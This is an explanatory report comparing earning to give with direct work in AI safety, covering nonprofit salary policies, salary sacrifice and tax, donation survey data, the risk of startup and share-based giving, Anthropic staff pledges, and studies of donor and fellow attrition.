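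Nonprofits that cannot match even the companies' cash pay lose staff. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI systems make decisions, has a budget of less than $3 million a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired away its staff at three or four times their pay, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Its head, Stella Biderman, turned down a venture capitalist who offered to raise $100 million if the laboratory gave up its charitable status. Universities lose people too, and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the experts it needs to govern what the companies build.

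### How nonprofits set pay

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, said in 2021 that it would pay 30% less than industry, starting at about $150,000 and rising to $315,000 for someone who could earn $450,000. It estimates the market rate from a person's past earnings, offers from other employers, or independent evaluators' estimates of what they could earn. Its median salary was later about $160,000.

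Under this rule everyone gives up the same proportion of their market pay, so the people with the best alternatives give up the most money. The person who could earn $450,000 gives up $135,000 a year, while a colleague whose salary under the rule is $150,000 gives up about $64,000. Two people doing the same work may also earn different salaries because one has a better outside offer. The rule works less well when much of the market rate is in shares. For a job that pays a $350,000 salary plus a $1.5 million stock award, 70% of the total is about $1.3 million, far more than any salary in the table. If Lightcone counts only the cash, the sacrifice is much larger than 30%.

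AIM pays staff according to need, regardless of seniority, performance or market rates. Staff work out a budget for a modest life, which they don't show AIM, then ask for a single figure and give their main reasons. AIM accepts requests that fit the policy and that it can afford, without negotiating. The average salary rose by only about £10,000, to well below the ceiling, although outsiders had told AIM that everyone would ask for the maximum.

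Until 2026 AIM's pay was nearly flat, at roughly £42,000–£55,000. At least three times in 18 months it lost its preferred candidate over a pay gap of about £5,000 a year. AIM could not have closed that gap under a flat scale without giving everyone the same rise, but paying by need lets it raise pay only for the candidate who needs it.

Paying by need would suit an AI safety group less well. A brilliant researcher without children or debts would get a low salary, while AI companies would base their offers on her skill, so the group would keep her only if she cared little about money.

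Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, wants its staff to earn enough to donate 10% comfortably. GiveWell reviews its chief executive's pay in depth about every three years, and a consultant compares it with pay elsewhere. Such a comparison can help a board defend the salary to critics. However, if many nonprofits base their salaries on one another's, a raise at one can spread to the others.

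### Salary sacrifice as a donation

Salary sacrifice means accepting less pay than your employer would give you. This is in effect a donation to your employer, but you and your employer pay less tax on it than on an ordinary donation.

Kaufman, in *Passing Up Pay*, written in 2022, compared the two for his family. In both cases, he and Julia Wise keep $99,000.

| | Donate half | Take less pay |
|---|---|---|
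| Salaries | $300,000 | $130,000 |
| Donations | $150,000 | $0 |
| Taxes the couple pay | $51,000 | $31,000 |
| Payroll taxes their employers pay | $22,000 | $9,000 |
| Left for the family | $99,000 | $99,000 |
| Money for good causes | $150,000 | $183,000 |

The last row follows from the others. The couple would cost their employers $322,000 on full pay and $139,000 on reduced pay, a saving of $183,000. The extra $33,000 would otherwise go to the government, because in Kaufman's example a donation reduces only federal income tax, and Social Security, Medicare and state taxes still apply to the donated money.

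A pay cut therefore provides 22% more money for good causes than donating, but the money has to go to the couple's employers. Donating is better if the couple can find a charity that does more than 1.22 times as much good per dollar as their employers.

The threshold is higher when the donor gets no tax relief, as with gifts to lobbying groups and election campaigns. Suppose someone pays Kaufman's payroll and state tax rates, and federal income tax at 24%. For each $10,000 of pay:

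| What she does with it | Amount the recipient gets | How much better than the employer the recipient must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up the pay | $10,765 | |
| Donates to a charity and deducts the gift | About $8,300 | 1.3 times |
| Donates to a lobbying group or candidate | About $6,300 | 1.7 times |

#### Kaufman's pay cuts

In January 2025 Kaufman found that he and Wise were $9,000 richer than when he left Google, although they had been giving away half their income. He then asked his employer, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, to cut his pay by 10%, or $15,000 a year (Kaufman 2025, *Voluntary Salary Reduction*). He was asking other people to fund his work and liked the idea of contributing too. In August he increased the cut to $135,000 a year, about 75%, because his salary had risen and Wise's employer had stopped allowing such cuts.

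Kaufman gave up $61,000 in salary in 2025 and another $22,500 in the first two months of 2026, according to *Donations*. On 1 March he went back to full pay to have more choice about where to give. At the end of March he gave $8,200 to two political campaigns, which he could not have supported by taking less pay. At the tax rates above, returning to full pay made sense only if he expected to find charities that did at least 1.3 times as much good per dollar as SecureBio, or campaigns that did at least 1.7 times as much.

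Kaufman did not want salary sacrifice to become a norm even while he was doing it. Your skills may be most useful at one organisation and your money at another. Junior staff and people without savings might also feel pressure to accept a cut they cannot afford. In 2022 he had also listed practical problems. Mortgage lenders count only the pay you receive. Asking to return to full pay can look disloyal, and it is strange to negotiate a raise when you could give yourself one by ending the cut.

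#### What the cut does to the employer's costs

While the 75% cut lasted, SecureBio paid about $45,000 for an engineer whose full salary was about $180,000. If he had left, a replacement would probably have cost the full amount. Kaufman warned in 2022 that an employer can forget this, because money it doesn't have to spend feels less real. A funder that bases next year's grant on last year's spending can make the same mistake. Form 990 would not correct it, because the form does not show forgone salary.

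Low pay also makes a charity look more cost-effective. Suppose two founders each take $35,000 instead of $90,000, cutting their charity's costs from $400,000 to $290,000. The charity appears to do 38% more good per dollar, though its work has not changed. This may mislead a donor who wants the charity to grow, because new staff may want the full $90,000. One charity founder has complained of losing a comparison with a competitor whose staff accepted lower pay. Evaluators could avoid the problem by using a standard salary for everyone when calculating costs and counting any pay that staff give up as donations.

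The benefit of a pay cut also depends on who would otherwise have paid the salary. Kaufman expected that large funders would have covered his full salary, so taking a cut left them more money for other grants. He was happy with that in 2022 because he generally liked their choices. A pay cut is less attractive in 2026 because Coefficient is short of grantmakers and may leave the saved money unspent.

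A pay cut does much more good at a group that is about to run out of money. One of Lightcone's leaders gave up their entire salary and donated about $300,000 to keep the organisation going.

### Arguments about higher pay

In AIM's staff survey of April 2026, 35% of staff said they would be at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their pay did not change. Of those surveyed, 47% relied on a partner, family or friends to make ends meet, and 88% were saving less than they wanted. Higher pay would therefore help with recruitment and retention, and it would open the jobs to people without savings or a well-paid partner. The survey covered only people who had accepted AIM's old salaries, so it missed anyone whom low pay had already put off.

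AIM's candidates were choosing between modest salaries, so £5,000 could change their minds, but it might not sway a researcher with a stock award from an AI company.

The usual reply is that lower pay attracts people who care about the work. When Greg Brockman set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, he offered ten researchers a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. But OpenAI was a prominent new laboratory with rich backers, so a small safety group is unlikely to get the same result. AIM also came to doubt that low pay is a good test of motive, because it selects people who can afford to work for less as well as people who care more.

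High pay does not guarantee that people will stay, either. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that four co-founders left Thinking Machines Lab, a richly funded AI company, within a year. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, while OpenAI had kept 67% and Meta 64%. OpenAI later offered more stock than its competitors to fend off recruiters. Many of those who left probably went to other employers that pay just as well, so these retention rates are weak evidence of how many people a nonprofit would keep by paying more.

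Some donors trust a charity more when its staff accept low pay. One wrote that he could understand why the chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism earned $227,461, but it did not inspire him to give. Another reader replied that a company might pay someone in that job at least twice as much. If donors judge charities by salaries, a charity may raise more money by paying less, even when it would get more done by paying more. Kaufman was particularly worried that funders might start to treat pay cuts as a sign of confidence in an organisation, since managers could then press staff to take them.

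Some people propose that charities offer market pay and let staff decide how much to give back. This would show donors what the work really costs and let staff give the money elsewhere. But a default can change what people do. Far more people donate their organs when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in. Some people who would accept a $100,000 salary without complaint might keep all of a $180,000 one, leaving the charity less money for other staff.

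Neither market pay nor the lowest acceptable pay is right in every case. Suppose a group can hire someone who does 100 units of good for $150,000, 200 units for $250,000, or 210 units for $350,000. The first extra $100,000 buys 100 more units, and the second buys only 10. The group should pay $250,000 unless it has a better use for the first extra $100,000, regardless of what a company would pay for the same job.

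### Can one donor keep one researcher?

Under Lightcone's rule, a person who could earn $450,000 in industry gives up $135,000 a year, which Ben's $150,000 would cover. Someone earning $150,000 at a group like EleutherAI would gain $300,000 to $450,000 by moving to a company that tripled or quadrupled her pay, so matching the offer would take two or three donors like Ben. Matching OpenAI's average stock award would take ten such donors. They would have to give every year, because the company can renew its offer.

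A large funder could afford to pay much more. Paying each of METR's 35 staff another $1.5 million a year would cost $52.5 million, about 5% of what Coefficient plans to give to AI safety in 2026. But other nonprofits would then have to pay more to keep their researchers, and much of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. Painter thinks clear regulation could also bring in more company staff, at no cost to donors.

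Few researchers are likely to need a full match, since those at METR already work without shares. Ben's donation helps most with someone who would stay for a smaller raise. METR says it can already raise the money it needs, so he would do better to look for a group that cannot. At EleutherAI, $150,000 would be more than 5% of the budget. A group of that size could use the money to double the pay of one researcher on $150,000, but her colleagues might resent it. Splitting it equally among ten people on that salary would give each a 10% raise, which would keep a researcher only if it was enough to change her mind.

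## Donation records: how a few donors give most of the money

Ben's $150,000 a year is an unusually large donation. When people in the effective altruism movement last reported their donations, anyone who gave $89,560 or more was in the top 1%. Comparisons that assume a six-figure donation therefore apply to very few of the people who say they are earning to give.

### What people report giving

The table combines two rounds of a regular survey of the movement, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* and *EA Survey 2020*. Both covered gifts in the previous year, and later rounds have not collected amounts.

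| | Gifts in 2018 | Gifts in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave a figure | 1,704 | 1,423 |
| Total | $16.1 million | $10.7 million |
| Median | $684 | $528 |
| Mean | $9,370 | $7,516 |
| Share of the total from the top 1.3% of donors | 57% | 60% |

The top 1.3% in 2019 were fewer than 20 people, and without them the mean would have been about $3,000. Six people who earned at least $1 million gave 35% of the total, an average of about $620,000 each.

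People in for-profit jobs who said they were earning to give made up about 15% of the sample and gave nearly half of the money, which suggests a mean donation of about $25,000. But the median person earning to give donated only $2,000, or 4.6% of their income. About a fifth gave $20,000 or more, while 38% gave less than $1,000. Only about 30% gave at least 10% of their income, and 80,000 Hours' definition sets the threshold at 20% for above-average earners. Many had joined the movement recently, and some may have been saving to give later. Among those who had joined between 2009 and 2014, the median was about $20,000, or 20% of income.

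Someone who would donate $2,000 a year should take almost any direct-work job she can get and would do reasonably well. Even for a junior post, leaders in 2024 put the median gap in value between a first and second choice at $50,000, or about $17,000 a year over three years.

The survey has much less data on donors to AI safety. Only a fifth of respondents said where any of their money went. Roughly 80 of them had given a total of about $418,000 to AI or long-term charities, while donations for global poverty came to $1.7 million.

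### One founder in a hundred

Suppose 100 people earn to give. Ninety-nine of them donate $20,000 a year each, for a total of $1.98 million. The other one founded a successful company and donates $20 million, which is 91% of the group's total. The mean donation is about $220,000, 11 times what each of the 99 gives. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values make up most of the total.

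The mean is the right figure for estimating how much the whole group will give, since a charity can multiply it by 100. A graduate who joins the group should expect to give $20,000, unless she has some reason to think she resembles the founder, such as a company that is already growing fast.

The mean is also hard to measure. If a researcher surveys 50 of the 100 people at random, the sample has a 50% chance of including the founder. The sample mean is about $420,000 if it does and $20,000 if it doesn't, and neither is close to the true mean. People who don't answer cause the same problem. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that only about 40% of highly engaged members complete its survey. If the founder had a 40% chance of answering, the researcher would more often than not miss the founder and conclude that the group gives less than a tenth of what it does.

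The real surveys have the same instability. Huw Thomas, who wrote up an earlier round, found that the mean gift rose by $3,664 between 2015 and 2016 while the median rose by $119. About 1,000 people reported figures for both years, so a single new gift of $2 million would have raised the mean by about $2,000. In 2019, British respondents were 11% of the sample and gave 41% of the money. When Rethink Priorities counted every gift above $100,000 as $100,000, the British share of donations was no longer out of proportion to their share of the sample.

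### What an average pledger gives in a lifetime

Giving What We Can uses many years of members' donation records to estimate how much a person who pledges 10% of their income gives before retirement. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, puts the average at about $100,000. Pledgers who record their gifts give $8,491 a year on average, but many stop recording, so over 35 years the average pledger records only about ten years' worth, or $88,000. Whitfield adds 14% for unrecorded gifts.

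Giving What We Can claims credit for much less than this $100,000 per pledge. Discounting later gifts by 3.5% a year reduces the figure to $61,000. About 77% of the money goes to charities that the organisation considers highly effective, and it estimates that a third of the donations would not have happened without it. That leaves about $15,000 per pledge.

The average pledger gives $100,000 over 35 years, or about $2,900 a year. Ben gives $100,000 in eight months. But the average leaves out four pledgers who each record more than $1 million a year, because a survey of large donors found no sign that Giving What We Can had influenced people who gave that much. Those four give at least $4 million a year, compared with about $33 million from all the other pledgers. Among donors who had not pledged, Whitfield left out anyone who gave $140,000 or more in a year, which removed about 45% of the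 money. These exclusions are reasonable for measuring the organisation's influence, but they hide how much the total depends on a few people.

#### The staff's own choice

The evaluation also compares the two paths for Giving What We Can's own staff. In 2023 and 2024 the organisation spent $3.9 million and, by its best guess, caused $27.5 million in donations to highly effective charities. Whitfield assumes the staff could have earned twice as much elsewhere and donated half, or $3.9 million. If the organisation's funders had also given its budget straight to good charities, the total would have been $7.9 million. So the staff raised about 3.5 times as much as they and their funders would otherwise have given.

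The result is sensitive to what the staff could have earned elsewhere. Under the evaluation's most pessimistic assumptions, they could have earned four times as much, and their work caused only $11.6 million in donations. Earning to give would then have produced $11.8 million, about the same. Outsiders have told the organisation that even its lower estimate of what staff could earn is too high, which would favour direct work. Fundraisers are unusual, however, because they can measure their output in dollars donated.

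### The largest funder's share

A foundation can give far more than the largest donors in these surveys. In 2021 Benjamin Todd estimated that the whole movement donated about $420 million a year, 60% of it through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient. Rethink Priorities guessed that ordinary members, the kind who answer its survey, gave about $44 million, roughly a tenth of Todd's total.

AI safety is at least as dependent on one funder. Coefficient gave about 58% of the money from the main funders in 2023 ($46 million of $80 million) and 74% in 2025 ($400 million of $540 million). It expects to give about 56% in 2026 ($1 billion of $1.8 billion). The totals come from different counts, so the share may not have risen and fallen as these figures suggest, but it is more than half in each year. Transformer reports that Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of the field's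 philanthropy.

This concentration makes the people who direct the money more valuable. Ben's $150,000 is 0.015% of the $1 billion that Coefficient plans to give, so a grantmaker who made that billion do 0.015% more good would match his donation. But groups that want to depend less on Coefficient have reason to prefer Ben's money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that studies the welfare of wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and that he saw an outsize role for midsize donors. His charity would benefit from such donors, but so would most AI safety groups.

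### Should donors take more risk?

If most of the money comes from a few very successful people, a person who earns to give might do better to found a company, or join one early for its shares, than to take a steady job. The usual argument is that a cause can absorb much more money than a person can before the next dollar becomes noticeably less useful. An extra $10,000 makes a big difference to someone who earns $30,000 but hardly affects someone who earns $1 million.

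Suppose Ben takes home $200,000 a year, lives on $50,000 and donates the rest. He could instead start a company, with a 10% chance of taking home $2 million a year and a 90% chance of $60,000. For simplicity, assume a selfish person gains equally from each doubling of income, a common assumption in economics.

| | Steady job | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | $200,000 | $254,000 |
| Certain income that a selfish person would find equally good | $200,000 | About $85,000 |
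| Average donation, if Ben lives on $50,000 either way | $150,000 | $204,000 |

A selfish person in Ben's position should keep the job, even though the start-up pays more on average. But Ben would donate 36% more on average by leaving for the start-up. Even if he succeeded, his $1.95 million would add only about 0.1% to what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, so his last dollar would do almost as much good as his first.

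Advocates of risk-taking add that people donate a larger share of their income as they get richer. Imagine ten people who earn $150,000 each and donate 10%, for a total of $150,000. If nine of them earned $75,000 instead and one earned $825,000, their combined income would be the same. But if the rich one donated half and the others still donated 10%, the group would give $480,000, more than three times as much.

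This second argument is weaker than it looks. The ten could give the same $480,000 by staying in their steady jobs and donating 32% each, and each would keep $102,000 for certain. The gain in the example comes from the winner donating a larger share, not from the risk. It is also unclear whether winners actually do this. Rethink Priorities found that donations rose roughly in proportion to income, with some sign of a larger share at the top. The eight respondents who earned between $500,000 and $1 million gave about $80,000 on average, at most 16% of their income. The evidence for very generous winners comes mainly from the six respondents who earned over $1 million.

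#### Most attempts fail

In the example, the start-up produces more donations on average only if its chance of success is above about 7%. At 5%, Ben would donate $107,000 a year on average, less than he does now. Nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance in advance, and founders have reasons to be optimistic. Even at 10%, Ben is nine times as likely to end up donating $10,000 a year as $1.95 million.

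Ben bears most of the cost himself. In the likely case, his income falls by 70%, and he may work longer hours and have to spend more on convenience. Someone with children or debts may need the whole $60,000 and donate nothing. But a failed founder who can donate only $10,000 a year gives up little in donations by switching to direct work, and may have learned to hire and manage people, which many AI safety groups need. Ben might also be able to return to a job like his old one.

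#### Returns fall faster for a small recipient

The argument assumes that Ben gives to a large field. Suppose he wants to support a single group with a budget of $1 million, and each doubling of its budget does the same amount of good. Then $1.95 million a year would be far more than it could use well, and the steady $150,000 does about 19% more good on average than the gamble. If the group's budget is $3 million, the gamble is better, but only by about 9% instead of 36%. Ben can avoid this problem by spreading a large donation across many groups, if he can find and judge them.

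#### Donors' fortunes rise and fall together

Suppose 1,000 people like Ben face this choice, and the field has $100 million a year from other sources. Assume again that each doubling of the field's money does the same amount of good. If their companies succeed or fail independently, about 100 will succeed, so the field can roughly predict how much it will receive in total. But if they all buy shares in the same industry, they will succeed or fail together.

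| What the 1,000 donors do | What they give each year | Certain sum that would do as much good |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their steady jobs | $150 million | $150 million |
| Start 1,000 unrelated companies | About $204 million | About $203 million |
| All make the same bet | 10% chance of $1.95 billion, otherwise $10 million | About $47 million |

The shared bet pays the same on average as the unrelated companies, but does only about a third as much good. In nine cases out of ten the field is short of money, and in the tenth it has more than it can use well.

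AI safety's donors come closer to all depending on the same investment. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year, according to Pollard, but its value still depends on the company, as does the wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's shares swung by more than $30 in their first three trading sessions. If the price rises, one more employee's donation will add little because the field will have billions from other people, and if it collapses, the employee will have little to give when the field needs it most.

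A lawyer or doctor who gives the same average amount therefore does more good than the employee, because she can still give after a crash. On the other hand, AI shares are likely to be worth most if AI advances quickly, which may be when safety work is most urgent. This helps only if good groups exist to spend the money then.

Kaufman told Transformer that even if the AI boom ended, nobody would claw back donated shares that employees had earned legitimately, whereas grants from the FTX Future Fund were clawed back.

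Gambling on a startup also means that only the founders who succeed decide where to give. If each of the 1,000 donors in steady jobs spends ten hours deciding, they spend 10,000 hours on $150 million. If 100 successful founders each spend 20 hours, they spend 2,000 hours on $195 million. Founders could reduce this loss of time spent deciding by agreeing in advance on a fund or grantmaker to choose for whoever succeeds.

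### What AI company staff have given

Anthropic's employees are the clearest case of people whose early shares could produce very large donations, partly because the company adds to what they give. Early employees could pledge up to half of their share grant, and Anthropic promised to match it three for one. It later offered new recruits a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of their grant, while those who had pledged under the old terms kept them. For a grant now worth $1 million, the most generous use of each scheme, before tax, looks like this:

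| | Early terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Anthropic adds | $1.5 million | $250,000 |
| Charities receive | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Employee keeps | $500,000 | $750,000 |

An early employee gives up 25 cents for every dollar that charities receive, and a later one gives up 50 cents. Ben would have to donate for more than 13 years to match the $2 million.

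Anthropic pays its match in Class N shares. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares carry no votes but otherwise have the same rights as ordinary shares, and they generally become ordinary shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity should therefore be able to sell them at the market price. The company's other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the match appeared as a non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic gave investors before the listing.

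Canelakes cites an estimate of $23 billion in pledged shares and $53 billion in matches, which is an average match of about 2.3 to one. If every pledge is matched either three for one or one for one, about two thirds of the pledged shares get the earlier three-for-one match. Anthropic has 5,300 employees and about half take part, so the average participant has pledged nearly $9 million, or less if the total includes pledges from former staff. As in the group with one founder, a typical participant has probably pledged far less than the average.

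#### Pledges and completed gifts

Staff can give away only what they can transfer. Before a company lists its shares, employees usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or its investors agree to buy some of their shares. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth, though Transformer reports that buyers were struggling to find people willing to sell. By June, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out a combined $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). OpenAI's staff still depend on such sales. The company completed a $7 billion purchase of staff shares and might put off its listing until 2027, according to Сарычева's Russian news report, *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*.

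Although Anthropic has listed, many of its employees cannot yet sell or give away most of their shares. For most holders, the restriction lasts up to 180 days from 18 November, or until mid-May 2027, but it could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results.

No one has published a total of what staff at either company have given to charity. Political gifts are easier to trace because American campaign records list donors' employers. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI regulation, according to Transformer. That is less than 0.002% of the estimated $23 billion in pledged shares, but campaign gifts come from cash and the law limits their size, so they are weak evidence of how many pledges people will keep.

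The giving record of past tech executives is only partly encouraging. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expected the sense of peril around AI to make AI donors act faster. Adam Nash also expects this generation to give quickly, but he runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually.

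Ordinary donors' plans are also an uncertain guide to what they will give. Among the few people Rethink Priorities could track between surveys, the median person gave about $60 more than planned. Across all respondents, the median gift was about $450 below the median plan from the year before. People who answer the survey twice are probably more committed than those who answer once, so the first figure is probably too optimistic.

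Someone who joins Anthropic now to earn to give gets the later matching terms and receives shares in a company already worth about $1.5 trillion. For her shares to grow tenfold, the company would have to be worth $15 trillion. She could still direct a lot of money to charity, since a fully matched quarter of a $1 million grant is worth more than three years of Ben's donations. But she would take much of the risk that the early employees took, with much less chance of earning what they did, and her wealth would rise and fall with that of the field's other donors.

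## Follow-up studies: who keeps giving and who stays in the work

Ben may no longer be donating or doing direct work in ten years. When someone stops, other people see only attrition, meaning that the donations end or the person leaves the field. One possible cause is value drift, a change in values or motivation that weakens an earlier commitment to do good. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift*, a post on the EA Forum, distinguishes this from lifestyle drift, in which changed circumstances make someone's values harder to act on. For example, a researcher might lose her visa and have to leave the city where all her colleagues live.

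Other people change path for good reasons. Kaufman gave much less after he left Google to do direct work, so a count of large donors would show him as a loss. The forum's entry on *Value drift* points out that even a real change of values can be an improvement, because people may become wiser. Most follow-up studies measure attrition but cannot establish its cause.

### Early members of the movement

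The best-known count, *Empirical data on value drift* (Joey, 2018), covers 38 people whom Joey met in his first year in the effective altruism movement and kept in touch with. He put 16 of them in a "50%" group, whose dedication was comparable to giving away half their income, and 22 in a "10%" group. The groups included direct workers as well as donors. About five years later, nine of the 16 and eight of the 22 were still at their original level. The other 55% had fallen below it, which is equivalent to losing about 15% of those remaining each year.

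However, Joey thought about three quarters of the people who left the 50% group had moved down to the 10% level, so only about two of the 16 had stopped altogether. The group's yearly dropout rate is therefore 11% if moving down counts as dropping out, and 3% if it doesn't. Joey also counted people who changed causes as staying, but someone who cares only about AI safety would count a donor who switched to malaria nets as a loss.

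In 2020 Benjamin Todd collected more data. He counted people as dropouts only if they had stopped engaging with the movement and had stopped working on anything it commonly considers high-impact. The yearly rates below assume that people leave at a constant rate.

| Group | People | Years | What counted as leaving | Share who left | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joey's acquaintances | 38 | 5 | A noticeable fall in dedication | 55% | 15% |
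| Early team at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 | Dropping out | 18% | 2% |
| Guests at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 | Doing less than the equivalent of keeping a 10% pledge | 14% | 3% |
| Speakers at the same retreat | 24 | 6 | The same | 4% | 1% |
| People in the 2014 Effective Altruism Survey | About 1,500 | 4 | Missing from the 2018 survey | About 40% | 12% |
| People whose career changes 80,000 Hours rated most highly | About 27 | About 2 | Dropping out | None | 0% |

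The survey estimate is the least direct. Hurford noted that about 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, while only 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined by 2014. The comparison works only if the same share of members answered in both years. For the small groups, Todd and his colleagues relied mostly on what they knew about each person, and one mistake can change the result. Todd wrote in 2020 that nobody else seemed to have left the early team in the previous two years, but a former member replied that one person had.

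Todd concluded that people with friends and colleagues in the movement leave less often. He guessed that over five years about 10% of the most engaged and best connected members would reduce their involvement, compared with 40% of people whose only involvement was a giving pledge. He expected the rate to fall the longer someone stayed. He also warned that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal. FTX collapsed two years later, so his estimates may be too low for the years since.

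### Who keeps a pledge

Giving What We Can has the longest donation records. In 2014, it very roughly estimated that 5% of its members dropped out each year. One reader of the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey guessed that 73% of the members who answered it were keeping their pledge, but thought the figure could be anywhere from 45% to 88%.

The organisation's 2025 evaluation is less encouraging. Whitfield combined the records of people who pledged between 2013 and 2023 and fitted a curve to the share who recorded any donation in each year:

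| Year of the pledge | Share recording a donation |
|---|---|
| First | 59% |
| Second | 44% |
| Third | 36% |
| Sixth | 29% |
| Long run | 28% |

Four in ten pledgers record no gifts even in their first year. The share who do record gifts then falls quickly and levels off, so a constant yearly dropout rate fits the pattern poorly. Those who continue to record gifts give about the same amount each year. The organisation's previous evaluation had found that the average pledger's giving held steady or rose, because increased giving by those who stayed made up for those who left. That was true of people who pledged before 2013 but not of recent members. The new approach cut the estimate of the average pledger's lifetime recorded giving from $136,000 to $88,000.

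Recording is optional, so some of the missing pledgers may still be giving. Whitfield's surveys of people who do not record donations found no real sign that most of them still give. The records may also include gifts that people no longer make, because a pledger can enter a monthly donation, cancel the payment and forget to update the entry. A preliminary check suggested that correcting these entries could lower recorded lifetime giving by 20% or more.

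These pledgers are only a rough match for Ben, because most promised a tenth of their income and the records don't show whether they chose their jobs for the pay.

### What becomes of AI safety fellows

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, roughly six months to two years after they had taken part. Of the 72 who answered (46% of those programmes' alumni), 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The share of all these alumni working on alignment would be 36% if no non-respondents were doing so and 90% if all of them were.

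One of the 72 was working on capabilities (making AI more powerful). A MATS staff member has since cited career records in which alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by only eight to one. Some alumni may have moved into capabilities after the survey, and those who had left safety work may have been less willing to answer it.

Later counts are similar. In its advert for the summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. MATS also ran a survey in 2025, which 123 people answered. It suggested treating the results as an upper bound because the respondents were likely to be the more engaged and successful alumni.

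Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids the problem of unanswered surveys by using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. About 80% appeared to be working in AI safety, and about 30 people, or 4.5%, were at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. Clay judged the jobs quickly, without a formal definition, and called the 80% a rough indication. The sample includes people who were still on a fellowship, which raises the figure. It also leaves out anyone who did not mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which may well include people who regretted it.

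Some people who stay in the field do not have a job in it. MATS followed up 18 people about five months after its spring 2024 extension, an extra research period for people who had completed the main programme. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for doctorates, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed, according to a comment on Hazell's *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026). The commenter suspected that the high retention figures partly reflect people moving from one temporary position to the next. In Clay's data, 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards.

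### Does a high salary wear down altruism?

Critics of earning to give predict that the job will change the donor. John Humphrys raised this worry in his 2011 radio interview with MacAskill, and David Brooks developed it in a 2013 *New York Times* column responding to the story of Jason Trigg, a donor who worked in finance. Brooks argued that everything people do changes them slightly and that they come to resemble the people they spend their days with. He thought that if their work is far removed from their deepest commitment, that commitment will gradually weaken, so a trader who joined a hedge fund to fight malaria will come to care more about the fund and less about malaria.

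MacAskill replied in *Doing Good Better* (2015) that people who notice their motivation fading can leave for a job that does good directly. They can also protect themselves by making friends on the same path and announcing their plans to donate. Some people, such as Bill Gates, have made fortunes and remained committed to giving. But people whose values have changed may see no reason to leave, and examples like Gates cannot show how many other rich people lost interest. The advice about friends is better supported, since well-connected people were the least likely to leave in Todd's data.

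Singer answered a related objection, that such a job makes people lose their integrity, in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015). He argued that people who earn to give live by their convictions more than most, because they believe they should do as much good as they can. This describes Trigg well when he took the job, but Brooks was predicting what would happen to him after years of doing it.

The follow-up data can't show whether either path makes people more likely to drop out, because nobody has compared similar people on the two paths. Joey's 50% group included people on both. Of the 24 speakers at the 2014 retreat, 20 were working at the movement's organisations in 2020, so their low dropout rate mostly reflects direct workers. But the organisers presumably invited them because they were already committed. Likewise, if traders left more often than researchers, that might be because less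 committed people choose trading.

A fairer test would follow people who applied for the same job, only some of whom got it. MATS could do this with the people it offered places or put on the waiting list for summer 2026. If it asked both groups about their work and donations in five years, it could see whether those who ended up in ordinary jobs had lost interest. The comparison would still be imperfect because the people with offers were stronger candidates.

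### Burnout and better offers

Direct work also has pressures that can lead people to leave. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, discusses a survey by Greenberg's team of about 80 people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. Among respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. People who were struggling may have been more likely to respond, and many who consider leaving never do.

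The figures may not be unusual either. A commenter on Hazell's post used a chatbot to find comparable figures for early-career academics, including one study in which 51% had considered leaving because work was harming their mental health. If the figures are typical, causes such as long hours and insecure jobs may explain them more than the burden of thinking about catastrophe does. Nobody asked the same questions of people who earn to give, and they may be just as tired.

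*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a forum post from summer 2026, points out that a programme can count someone as a successful placement even if they leave six months later. It describes a newcomer who was already well connected in the field and planned a major life change to work in it, but burned out and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone did not seem to explain it. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people in AI safety often work, live and socialise together, so they rarely get a break from the subject. Todd thought close ties keep people involved, but they may also make the work unbearable for some people.

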